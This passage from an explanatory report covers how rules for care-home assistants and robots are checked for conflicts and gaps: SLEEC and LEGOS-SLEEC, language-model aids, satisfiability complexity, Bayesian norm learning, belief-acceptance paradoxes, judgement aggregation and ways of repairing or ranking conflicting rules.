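The formulas for B and C leave out time, which many real rules depend on. SLEEC, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, is a language for writing timed rules in something close to English, so that lawyers and ethicists can use it as well as engineers. In SLEEC, the care home's two rules might read:

- B: when RelativeAsks then not TellRelative within 60 minutes unless residentAgreed
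- C: when RelativeAsks then TellRelative within 30 minutes

"RelativeAsks" is the trigger, and what follows "then" is the response. Capitalised names stand for events, and lowercase names stand for measures, which are facts the system can look up. The "unless" clause, called a defeater, cancels the response and can replace it with another. An "otherwise" clause can specify what to do if a deadline passes.

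LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) describe, translates these rules into first-order logic, whose formulas can refer to every event of some kind. Rule C becomes: for every question q there is an answer t such that

time(q) ≤ time(t) ≤ time(q) + 30

The tool then uses a solver to check for each of the five problems. To find situational conflicts, it looks for a required event that is forbidden throughout its time window. For example, if a relative asks at noon and the resident has not agreed, rule C requires an answer by 12:30, but rule B forbids one until 13:00.

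Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) give a less obvious example in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, from a robot that helps people at home. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When it finds somebody on the floor, it must call within four minutes if the person assents, and otherwise must not call for four minutes. Suppose the robot finds somebody who refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. It must then call within three minutes of finding the person, but must not call for four. If the alarm instead sounds three minutes after the robot finds the person, the rules don't conflict, because the ban ends before the deadline.

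The same rules are also too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot may never call promptly for the people who need help most. To correct this, the robot would need a way to check whether the person responds.

The 2026 paper *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* describes a conflict much like the one between B and C. One rule requires a system to notify a caregiver, and another blocks the notification to protect the user's privacy and autonomy.

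An older SLEEC tool compares rules two at a time, which is not always enough. Suppose the home has these three:

- After a fall, call the doctor within an hour.
- After calling the doctor, tell the resident's daughter within an hour.
- After a fall, do not tell the daughter for two hours.

Staff can obey any two of these rules but not all three. LEGOS-SLEEC considers the whole set together, so it would find this contradiction.

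Its method for situational conflicts is less complete. Suppose the third rule instead forbids telling the daughter for 24 hours after the resident withdraws her agreement. If the resident withdraws it in the morning and falls at lunchtime, staff will have to break a rule. They can still call the doctor, as the fall requires, so the tool could miss that the fall had made a conflict inevitable, although it would detect the conflict that follows the call. Feng and colleagues call these cases "transitive" conflicts and leave them out of their method.

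When LEGOS-SLEEC finds a conflict, it shows the user a sequence of events that leads to it and highlights the clauses responsible. It finds these clauses by tracing the solver's derivation back to the original rules. When the rules are insufficient, it shows a sequence in which the bad outcome happens even though everybody obeys them. Early versions also listed the value of every measure at every moment. In one case users needed only three of the 15 values, so Kolyakov and colleagues removed the irrelevant ones. Four people who tried both versions worked faster with the new one, but part of the difference came from its autocomplete.

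### How well the checker worked

For the 2024 evaluation, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for nine systems, which ranged from care robots to a drone that detects tree disease. The writers reviewed their rules by hand before running LEGOS-SLEEC, which took 21 to 49 seconds per system on a laptop. They then judged which of the reported problems were real.

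| Problem | Real | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in every case | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict in some situations | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

These figures add up to 68 real problems, although the paper's abstract gives 62. By either count, the tool found many problems that a careful manual review had missed. Each of the 20 conflicts involved only two or three rules and depended on the values of two or three of the 20 or more measures, which helps explain why people overlooked them.

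More than half of the problems were gaps rather than conflicts. That proportion depends partly on how many bad outcomes the writers thought to list. The writers also co-wrote the paper, though they did not help develop the tool. The evaluation shows how many of the reported problems were real, but not how many real problems the tool missed.

### What language models add

LEGOS-SLEEC misses some problems because it treats every term as unrelated to every other. If one rule forbids "TellRelative" and another requires "DiscussTestResults", the solver finds no conflict, because nothing in the formulas connects the two. In a later study of the same rules, *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) found some of the missed problems by having a language model suggest such connections. It proposed 103, for example that two events could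 never happen together, and most of the human reviewers accepted 53 of them.

With the accepted connections added, the checker found 13 more problems, including six contradictions that arose in every case. The earlier evaluation had found no contradictions of that kind. A builder who relied on the earlier result would have deployed rules that nobody could obey once certain events occurred.

But about half of the suggestions were wrong, so people still have to review them. A wrong connection can produce a false alarm, or it can hide a conflict by making the solver treat a possible situation as impossible. The reviews took 4 to 30 minutes per system.

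Feng, Marsso and colleagues also tested how much checking matters when people write rules more thoroughly. A lawyer and a doctor used a systematic procedure, without automatic checks, to write rules for a robot that helps people with dementia. Their 57 rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. Two other people wrote 19 rules for a different system without the procedure. Those rules had no conflicts but covered fewer of the system's abilities. With both the procedure and the checker, the two pairs wrote sets of 26 and 28 rules and removed every problem the checker found, though this took at least twice as long.

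Language models can also explain what a checker has found. The older pairwise tool reports a conflict as a list of events and clock ticks, which few lawyers can interpret. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a program that explains this output and suggests two repairs. Two small groups each had 25 minutes to correct a set of four faulty rules. Both groups corrected all four with the language model's help, but only two of four when they worked on another system without it. Some of the suggested repairs contained syntax errors. Running the checker again after each repair would catch these errors and any new conflict the repair caused.

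### What checking costs

The solver takes 21 to 49 seconds, but preparing and evaluating the nine case studies took about 140 hours because people had to agree on the rules, define every term and choose every time limit.

A translation can also change a rule without anybody noticing. SLEEC tests an "unless" condition at the moment of the trigger. If a resident agrees ten minutes after her son asks, the English version of B lets the assistant answer him, but the SLEEC version above still forbids it for another 50 minutes. The checker would report a conflict that the assistant could have avoided by asking the resident. Calinescu and colleagues describe a related difficulty with time scales, since consent may last for days or weeks while a robot's sensors and decisions work in fractions of a second.

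The search can also become very long, because n yes-or-no statements have 2ⁿ combinations. One of the nine systems, a robot that dresses people, has 42 measures. Even if each were only a yes or no, there would be about 4.4 trillion combinations at a single moment. The checker needed only about 20 seconds for this system, because a solver seldom tries combinations one by one. It derives consequences, as it did with B and C, and each consequence can rule out many combinations at once.

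Nobody has found a method proven to check every set of rules for conflicts quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Propositional satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from yes-or-no statements can be true, is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and that a fast method of finding solutions would provide a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

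Many computer scientists used to make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of statements (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). The assumption seemed reasonable because more than 50 years of effort had produced algorithms that "barely improve on brute force" (Beame, 2024, *CSE 599I Course Notes*).

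In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. According to Aaronson (2026), its algorithm solves 3-SAT, a standard form of the problem, in a time that grows roughly like

exp(n / √log n)

This is slower than exponential growth but much faster than any fixed power of n. The improvement also grows slowly, since √log n only doubles as n rises from 100 to 100 million.

The refutation removes the basis for the old claim that checking rules must take exponential time in the worst case, but it does not make a builder's solver any faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm simply tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store. Nor does the refutation settle P versus NP, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

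Looking for conflicts is generally harder than checking satisfiability, because the solver has to find a situation and also show that every possible action in it breaks a rule. A builder can limit the time and the number of events that the solver considers. If the solver reaches the limit without an answer, the builder should record the result as unknown, not as free of conflicts.

### When the checker finds nothing

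Rule A on its own passes every test for conflicts, even if it is the wrong rule. A check for over-restriction could reveal the mistake, but only if someone had listed passing on news with consent among the assistant's purposes. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. For the same reason, it is hard to say when a list of purposes is long enough.

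Rules that never put any one person in a dilemma can still make different people's duties clash. McConnell calls freedom from the first kind of conflict internal harmony and freedom from the second social harmony. Suppose two nurses have each promised a different family the home's only private room at three o'clock. Either nurse can keep her promise, but they can't both keep theirs. A checker will find this conflict only if the builder has modelled both nurses and the room.

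Finally, an agent can break rules that it could have obeyed. Calinescu and colleagues describe a version of the home-help robot that was accidentally designed to deal with its current task before responding to an emergency. In a simulation, a person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal, and later agreed to a call for help. The robot called five minutes after the fall, although its rule allowed only four. Because the fault was in the robot's design, engineers could find it only by checking a model of the robot against the rules.

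## Why Bayesian updating does not guarantee consistent rules

An assistant that learns its rules by Bayesian updating still needs a conflict checker. The laws of probability require a kind of consistency among its beliefs about the rules, but the rules themselves can conflict.

### Coherent beliefs about conflicting rules

Degrees of belief are probabilistically coherent if they obey the laws of probability, including across logically related statements. A coherent assistant that gives 0.7 to "B is a rule here" must give 0.3 to "B is not a rule here". But it can be confident of both "B is a rule here" and "C is a rule here", because the home could have both rules.

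Coherence may even require the assistant to conclude that the home's rules conflict. Suppose it starts at even odds on each rule, independently, and hears two rebukes. One is for a nurse who talked without consent, the other for a nurse who refused to answer a daughter. If each rebuke favours the corresponding rule by 24 to 1, both rules rise to 0.96. For any two statements,

P(B and C) ≥ P(B) + P(C) − 1

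so the assistant must be at least 0.92 sure that the home has both rules, which conflict whenever a relative asks about a resident who has not agreed. This is a reasonable thing to believe about a care home, since even the experts in the LEGOS-SLEEC evaluation overlooked conflicts in their own rules.

To exclude conflicts, the builder has to assign prior probabilities to whole sets of rules, with zero for every set that contains a conflict. The table shows how this changes the assistant's response to the two rebukes.

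| Rules in force | Prior, conflicts allowed | After the rebukes | Prior, conflicts excluded | After the rebukes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| B only | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| C only | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

If the home does have both rules, an assistant with the second prior can never learn this. It will remain uncertain which of the two rebukes was a mistake. Excluding conflicting sets makes sense for an assistant learning what is right, if the builder thinks morality never makes incompatible demands. For learning a home's norms, it is safer to give conflicting sets a low but nonzero prior. With 0.01 on "both" and 0.33 on each of the other sets, the same two rebukes would raise "both" to 0.26, and further evidence could raise it more.

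### Too many sets to score

The apple-gathering experiments by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use 68 candidate rules, which make 2⁶⁸ possible sets, or about 3 × 10²⁰. A computer that scored a billion sets a second would need more than 9,000 years to update after a single action, and it would also have to check every set for conflicts.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used a mean-field approximation, which treats the rules as independent. The learner stores one probability for each of the 68 rules, and the probability that several rules all hold is the product of their separate probabilities. When somebody acts, the learner updates each rule's probability separately, based on how likely the action would be if that rule were the only one in force. The prior also treats the rules as independent, so two rules that conflict start with the same joint probability as two that do not.

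### What separate updating loses

Suppose that before answering a relative's question, nurses often walk to the resident's room. The assistant can see the walk but cannot hear what happens inside. Two possible rules would explain it:

- The permission rule: ask the resident before telling a relative about her health.
- The check-up rule: look in on the resident before reporting on her health.

The two rules are independent, and each has a prior probability of 0.1. A nurse makes the walk with probability 1 if either rule is in force and 0.1 if neither is. The assistant sees three nurses make the walk.

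To get the exact answer, the agent has to consider the four possible sets of rules together. Both rules hold with prior probability 0.01, each holds alone with probability 0.09, and neither holds with probability 0.81. Updating on the three walks multiplies the last of these by 0.1³, giving 0.00081, and leaves the others unchanged. The posterior probability of the permission rule is therefore 0.10 / (0.19 + 0.00081), or about 0.52.

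Separate updating compares the permission rule only with having no rule. Its odds start at 1 to 9 and rise by a factor of 1,000, to about 111 to 1. The check-up rule is updated in the same way.

| After three walks | Exact | Separate updating |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule holds | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Check-up rule holds | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Both hold | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Neither holds | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

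Both methods lead to the correct conclusion that some rule is in force. But separate updating gives each rule full credit for the evidence, when the two rules should share that credit. More walks would not correct this, because the exact probability of each rule would never rise above 0.53, while the separately updated probabilities would approach 1.

The error matters when the assistant learns more. If the manager confirms that nurses must look in on residents, the check-up rule fully explains the walks, and the exact probability of the permission rule falls back to 0.1. Statisticians call this explaining away. With separate updating, the permission rule's probability stays at 0.99 because the assistant has no record that the two rules were alternative explanations for the same walks.

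Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this is probably why their newcomer accepted overlapping norms. Some of its 68 candidate norms implied others. For example, a cleaner who always cleans a river more than 30% dirty also obeys a rule to clean one more than 40% dirty. Accepting both rules does no harm, since the stricter duty covers the looser one, although it may lower the newcomer's precision score. Accepting a wrong rule can do harm when it explains the same behaviour as the right one but requires different actions in other situations. An assistant that wrongly accepted the permission rule would refuse to answer a daughter whenever her mother was asleep.

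As one remedy, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest inferring probabilities for single norms first and then combining them into probabilities for sets. A builder could also limit the size of the sets. If at most five of the 68 rules are in force, about 11 million sets remain, which a computer can score exactly. Or the assistant could look for cases where the rival rules predict different behaviour, such as when a resident has already agreed in writing. If a nurse then answers the resident's son without going to the room, and nurses never break the check-up rule, the assistant can eliminate that rule, and the exact probability of the permission rule rises from 0.52 to 0.99.

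### Accepting rules one at a time

Even with exact probabilities, the assistant has to decide which rules to follow. One simple policy is to accept every rule whose probability is above a fixed threshold, as the newcomer in the apple world did at 0.95. This policy applies what philosophers call the Lockean thesis, the idea that it is rational to believe whatever is sufficiently probable.

Suppose the assistant accepts ten independent rules, each with probability 0.95. The probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false. With 59 such rules, the probability that at least one is false is just over 0.95, so that claim also passes the threshold for acceptance. The assistant then accepts all 59 rules and also accepts that they are not all true.

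This is the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author believes every statement in her book, but also reasonably believes that a book of that length contains a mistake. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) attributes the problem to conjunction. Anything that follows from a single accepted claim is at least as probable as that claim, so it passes the threshold too. The assistant can reach a conclusion below the threshold only by combining several accepted claims.

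If an agent's probabilities are coherent, a small set of highly probable claims cannot be contradictory. When claims cannot all be true, at least one is false in every possible situation, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. A claim with probability 0.95 adds only 0.05 to that total, so a contradictory set of such claims must contain at least 20.

Accepting 20 probable claims can be enough to produce an inconsistency. Suppose 20 residents have agreed that staff may talk to their relatives, and the night shift reports that one of them has changed her mind but doesn't say which one. For each resident, the assistant is 0.95 sure that her agreement still stands. It accepts all 20 claims, so it is certain to break rule B if all 20 families call that evening. None of these claims directly contradicts another, but together with the report they imply a contradiction. Vallinder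 calls such a set implicitly inconsistent.

If every claim in a set meets the threshold but the claims cannot all be true, the set must contain at least 1/(1 − threshold) claims, which is 100 at a threshold of 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) points out that inconsistency can arise however high the threshold is. The same paper discusses Keith Lehrer's proposal to accept a highly probable claim only if it is more probable than every alternative. If 20 residents are equally likely to have withdrawn, this rule accepts no claim about who did. But if one resident were very slightly less likely than the others to have withdrawn, the rule would accept only the claim that she did not, which seems arbitrary.

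A builder who knows how many claims the assistant will accept can set the threshold high enough that all of them could be true together. A threshold of 0.97 is enough for 30 claims. This guarantees only that the home could have all the rules the assistant accepts, and those rules may still conflict, as B and C do. The guarantee also requires coherent probabilities, but updating each rule separately can give a probability of 0.99 to each of two rules that cannot both be in force.

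### Leitgeb's stability condition

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, responds to these problems with a stricter standard. A claim is stable if it would stay above the threshold whatever the learner found out, as long as the new evidence did not rule the claim out altogether:

P(claim | evidence) > threshold, for all evidence compatible with the claim

*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) analyses a version in which the learner accepts the strongest stable claim and everything that follows from it. The accepted claims cannot contradict one another, because they all follow from a single claim that is possible.

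With a threshold of one half, every possibility that the claim leaves open must be more probable than all the possibilities it excludes put together. The earlier example had three complete policies: staff need the resident's agreement always (0.40), always except in emergencies (0.35), or never (0.25). The first policy on its own is not stable, because the other two add up to 0.60. The claim that ordinary disclosures need agreement leaves the first two policies open, and each is more probable than the third. The assistant therefore accepts that claim and takes no position on emergencies. After the night shift's message, it would accept nothing about who withdrew, so it would have to ask.

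The condition has odd results when there are many rules. If thirteen independent rules each have probability 0.95, the probability that all are true is 0.51. This is more than all other possibilities combined, so the assistant accepts all thirteen. Adding a fourteenth independent rule with the same probability lowers the probability that all are true to 0.49. The strongest stable claim is then that at least two of the fourteen rules hold, so the assistant no longer accepts any particular rule.

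An irrelevant detail can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant gives rule B a probability of 0.6, whether or not the manager is on duty today, and thinks it equally likely that she is or isn't. If it knew which, it would accept B either way, since 0.6 is more than 0.4. While it does not know, the two possibilities in which B holds have a probability of 0.3 each. This is less than the 0.4 total for the possibilities in which B is false, so the assistant does not accept B. Mierzewski finds that stable acceptance fails even weak forms of this kind of reasoning by cases. Stable acceptance also violates the AGM postulates, a standard set of principles for revising all-or-nothing beliefs.

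Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, object to the stability theory with the example of somebody who flips a coin until it lands heads. It seems reasonable to believe that this will take at most, say, seven flips. But under the stability theory, the only informative belief they can have about the number of flips is that there will be just one.

Their own proposal makes belief relative to a question. The learner selects possible answers from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the threshold, then believes that the truth is among them. For the question "which of these ten rules hold?", with each rule at 0.95 and a threshold of 0.9, the assistant would believe that at least nine of the ten hold. This belief is sensible and consistent with everything else it believes in answer to that question. But if somebody asks about the rules one at a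 time, the assistant will accept each of them, and the preface paradox returns. A builder who uses this method should therefore choose questions about the whole set of rules the assistant must follow together.

### Knowing every consequence

Coherence is also harder to achieve than it sounds. As with the manager's family principle, a statement can't be more probable than anything it implies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

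An ideal Bayesian must know every logical truth, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. Whether a set of 30 rules contains a conflict is a matter of logic once every term has an exact definition. An ideal Bayesian would therefore already know the answer and learn nothing from a conflict checker. A real assistant doesn't know until it runs the checker, and Bayes' rule does not determine how confident it should be beforehand.

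The same difficulty affects the traditional argument for coherence, that anyone without it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money (a Dutch book). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that a bookmaker can construct such bets by knowing just one logical fact that the other person doesn't. Nobody who is still working out the consequences of her beliefs can meet this standard of coherence.

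A builder can at least use a computer to check whether the assistant's present probabilities are coherent. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) explains this problem, which computer scientists call probabilistic satisfiability. Given some formulas and a probability for each, the task is to determine whether any probability distribution over the possible combinations of true and false produces those probabilities. Bruno de Finetti proved that such a distribution exists exactly when no Dutch book is possible.

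In one of Finger's examples, a doctor thinks that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, and each gene turns up in 60% of the patients. Both claims sound plausible, but they are inconsistent, because three genes at 60% each average 1.8 genes per patient and the doctor's theory requires at least 2. A bettor could exploit the doctor by betting on the data and against the theory. With a stake of 1 on each bet, the doctor would lose at least 0.2 however many of the genes a patient had.

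Probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete, like the ordinary satisfiability problem that conflict checkers solve. It stays NP-complete for some kinds of formula whose ordinary satisfiability is easy to check. By one theorem, if k probabilities are coherent, some distribution over at most k + 1 combinations will produce them. Coherent probabilities for 68 rules therefore need at most 69 of the 3 × 10²⁰ rule sets. Finding those sets is the hard part. The algorithm that Finger describes adds one set at a time and uses a satisfiability solver to choose the next.

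### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a standard for reasoners that have not yet worked everything out. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 0.7 will buy or sell the share for 70 cents. A slow process proves more and more theorems over time, while traders, which are programs that run in a reasonable time, use each day's prices to choose trades. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

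Suppose the assistant's prices for "these rules conflict" and "these rules do not conflict" add up to $1.10 every day. A trader could sell it one share of each daily, pay out $1 per pair when the answer arrived, and keep 10 cents per pair. A logical inductor must therefore bring the total close to $1, even if the answer takes years.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. They also show that a logical inductor's probabilities converge and are fully coherent in the limit. Before it can prove a claim, a logical inductor learns to estimate the claim's probability from statistical patterns. For example, it gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. An assistant could do the same for a set of rules before the checker has finished with it. If a third of similar rule sets have turned out to contain a conflict, the assistant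 should start with a probability of about one third that this set does too.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on this problem. But Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions are worth working on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. A care home cannot wait that long, so the builder still has to run the checker and decide what the assistant should do while the answer is unknown.

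### Majorities that contradict themselves

An assistant can also learn inconsistent rules from people who are each consistent. Suppose it asks three nurses about a resident who seemed to nod when someone mentioned her son. All three accept that staff may tell the son about her health if and only if she agreed and was well enough to decide.

| | Did she agree? | Was she well enough to decide? | May staff tell her son? |
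|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | yes | no | no |
| Nurse 2 | no | yes | no |
| Nurse 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each nurse's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers cannot all be right. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court with the same pattern of votes on whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is liable.

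They prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group that judges at least two separate claims, their conjunction and the denial of that conjunction. No method of combining the members' judgements can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It gives every person the same influence.
- It treats every claim in the same way, so that the group's answer on a claim depends only on the members' answers to that claim.
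- Its results are always complete, consistent and closed under logic, meaning that the group also accepts whatever its accepted claims imply.

Each solution gives up one of these conditions. The manager could decide alone, which removes the equal influence. Or the nurses could vote only on whether the resident agreed and whether she was well enough, and let their answers settle what staff may do. This second method can override even a unanimous view about the final decision. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each of three claims: the danger is serious, the device would work, and the loss is bearable. Voting on the claims would therefore approve the purchase. But each worker rejects one of the claims, so all three would vote against the purchase itself.

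Majority voting gives consistent answers if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose answers are consistent. Discussion might bring the nurses' views closer to this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

List and Pettit's theorem applies to yes-or-no judgements, not probabilities, so a Bayesian assistant can avoid the inconsistency by treating the nurses' answers as evidence. Suppose each nurse is right 80% of the time on each of the first two questions, independently, and the assistant starts at even odds on both. Two yeses and a no on each question raise the probability that its answer is yes to 0.8, so the probability that staff may tell the son is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The nurses' answers to the third question add no evidence, because they follow from their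 answers to the first two. If the assistant had asked only the third question, the same nurses' answers would have given a probability of 0.24.

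## Repairing conflicts and acting on uncertain rules

An assistant can be 0.92 sure that the care home has both rule B (do not tell relatives health details unless the resident has agreed) and rule C (answer relatives' questions), and still not know what to do when a daughter asks about her mother, who has not agreed. Sometimes it can ask the mother, and if she agrees, it can obey both rules. If she refuses, or is too ill to answer, it can obey only one of them.

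### Dropping, narrowing or ranking a rule

The manager could drop a rule, add an exception to it, or rank one rule above the other. The table shows what the assistant should do under each change, including in two situations where the original rules did not conflict.

| Repair | Relative asks, resident has not agreed | Relative asks, resident has agreed | Nobody asks, resident has not agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
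| Drop B | must tell | must tell | may tell |
| Drop C | must not tell | may tell | must not tell |
| Add an exception to C | must not tell | must tell | must not tell |
| Rank B above C | must not tell | must tell | must not tell |

Dropping a rule keeps the list short, and it is the right repair for a rule that nobody follows any more. But it also changes how staff handle cases that caused no trouble. Without B, they may ring a son with news his mother wanted to keep private, and without C, a nurse may refuse to talk to a daughter whose mother wants her to know everything.

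The exception ("answer relatives' questions if the resident has agreed") and the ranking both change only the cases where the rules conflict, and they give the same results in the table. Their results can differ once somebody edits B. Suppose the manager later lets staff tell relatives in an emergency without the resident's agreement. Under the ranking, B no longer forbids this, so C applies again and the assistant must answer. Under the exception, C still covers only residents who have agreed, so the assistant may answer but doesn't have to. The advantage of the exception is that the manager can read the whole rule in one sentence.

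A program can turn a ranking of rules into exceptions. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) describes a method that switches off the lower rule whenever the program can show that the condition triggering the higher rule holds. Rule C becomes "answer relatives' questions, unless the program can show that the resident has not agreed". If the resident's record is blank, the program can't show that, so it answers. A builder who uses this method should make a blank record count as a refusal.

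With many rules, the builder may also need to compare combinations of breaches. *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms* (2024) sorts norms by importance and lets a program relax the softer ones to fit the facts of a situation. Its preference order ranks whole sets of relaxed norms, so a builder could specify that breaking two minor rules is better than breaking one serious one.

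Ranking the rules ignores the stakes, since it gives the same answer whether the daughter asks how her mother slept or asks if her mother is still alive. Replacing the strict rules with numerical weights would take the stakes into account but give up outright bans. Referring the conflict to a person avoids having to settle it in advance. This suits rare and serious conflicts, but a manager who gets ten such requests a day may start approving them without much thought.

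### Revising beliefs and revising norms

The standard theory of how to restore consistency is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes somebody who accepts or rejects statements outright, without probabilities, and who accepts everything that follows from what she accepts. When she learns something new, she should accept it, keep as many of her old beliefs as possible, and end up with consistent beliefs if the new statement is itself consistent. If the new statement is consistent with her old beliefs, she gives up nothing. If it isn't, she gives up enough of them that the rest no longer imply its denial, and then adds it. Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to give up, so the theory also needs to rank them by "entrenchment", which is how reluctant she is to give each one up.

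Treating the home's rules as ordinary beliefs produces odd results. In the solver's formulas from the section on checking, B and C together imply that whenever a relative asks, the resident has agreed. Suppose the assistant learns that a resident has not agreed, and then that her son is asking. AGM would allow it to restore consistency by concluding that she agreed after all. But a duty is not evidence that anyone has fulfilled it, so when norms conflict, the builder has to hold the facts fixed and let only the norms change.

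AGM also requires the learner to accept all new information. That is reasonable for a reliable observation, but a visitor who announces a rule at the front desk has not given the home a new rule, so somebody has to decide who has the authority to make one.

The requirement to keep as much as possible carries over better. One consequence of C is "if a relative asks and the resident has agreed, tell", which doesn't conflict with B. An assistant that gives up C but keeps this consequence has in effect added an exception to C. If it stores only the rules as the manager wrote them, it loses the consequence when it deletes C.

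Bayesian updating, by contrast, never deletes a rule unless the evidence would be impossible under that rule. After two colleagues stayed silent, rule A (never tell relatives) had a probability of 0.04. If a colleague then objects to a disclosure the resident had agreed to, the same likelihoods as before (0.8 for an objection under A and 0.05 under B) raise A's probability to 0.41. An AGM learner that had rejected A would have no record of how close A came to being accepted.

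But Bayesian updating doesn't repair conflicts either, and the assistant could remain 0.92 sure of each of two conflicting rules indefinitely. Updating can help the assistant choose a repair if it treats "B outranks C" and "C outranks B" as rival hypotheses. If staff follow the home's ranking 90% of the time, seeing two nurses independently refuse to answer a relative favours the first hypothesis by 81 to 1.

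### Agents that learn from reasons

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, designed an agent that learns both its rules and their ranking from corrections. The agent uses reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, but a separate module filters out actions that conflict with its moral duties. The module uses default rules, which apply unless something overrides them. A successor, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), describes the main attraction of this approach, which is that a stronger reason can override a weaker one without eliminating it. An assistant that withholds news because B outranks C still has a reason to help the daughter, for instance by offering to ask her mother.

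In the main example, a robot has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water and drown unless the robot pulls them out. If it walks into somebody on the bridge, it pushes that person in. Suppose it has learned two default rules but no ranking:

- If somebody is on the bridge, wait.
- If somebody is drowning, rescue them.

Now one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge. The robot checks whether any next step would comply with both rules. None would, because the rescue requires stepping onto the bridge. The robot then looks for what the philosopher John Horty calls a proper scenario. This is a set containing exactly the rules whose conditions hold, whose conclusions don't conflict with the rest of the set, and which no applicable higher-ranked rule contradicts. Each rule on its own forms such a set, so the robot picks one at random. If it picks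 waiting, the module removes the step onto the bridge from the robot's options, and the robot stays where it is.

A "moral judge" (a person or a program) then tells the robot which duty it should have followed and why. Here, the robot should have attempted a rescue because somebody is drowning. The robot already has this rule, so it only ranks it above the one it just followed; otherwise, it would also have added the rule. The next time the duties conflict, the rescue rule forms the only proper scenario.

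Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built and tested this agent, with a program as the judge. The robot delivered every parcel over 1,000 test episodes. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot rescued them each time. It also detected 44 conflicts and pushed somebody off the bridge once for each, as its ranking required.

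Those pushes were apparently unnecessary, because in this simulation the robot had time to let the other person cross first and still reach the one in the water. A rival agent, which learned from a weighted sum of rewards, did that. Dargasz replies that the judge didn't know how long anybody could stay afloat, and that the rival had only learned a quirk of one simulation. The rival did adapt badly to changes. After Dargasz changed which of two bridges was blocked, the rival delivered the parcel in only 477 of 1,000 episodes and pushed people in 195. It performed well again once Dargasz had recalculated the weight, from 1.95 to 2.49, and retrained it. Dargasz thinks the likely cause was training a single network to pursue every goal, so the result is evidence against that design more than against weighting rewards in general.

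A ranking could also take time into account. Dargasz suggests that not pushing should come first if the robot expects to arrive in time after waiting, and that rescuing should come first otherwise. Somebody then has to choose how likely the rescue must be to succeed after waiting. Dargasz calls such a number an "ethical hyper-parameter" and argues that the judge, not the programmer, should set it.

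### When corrections disagree

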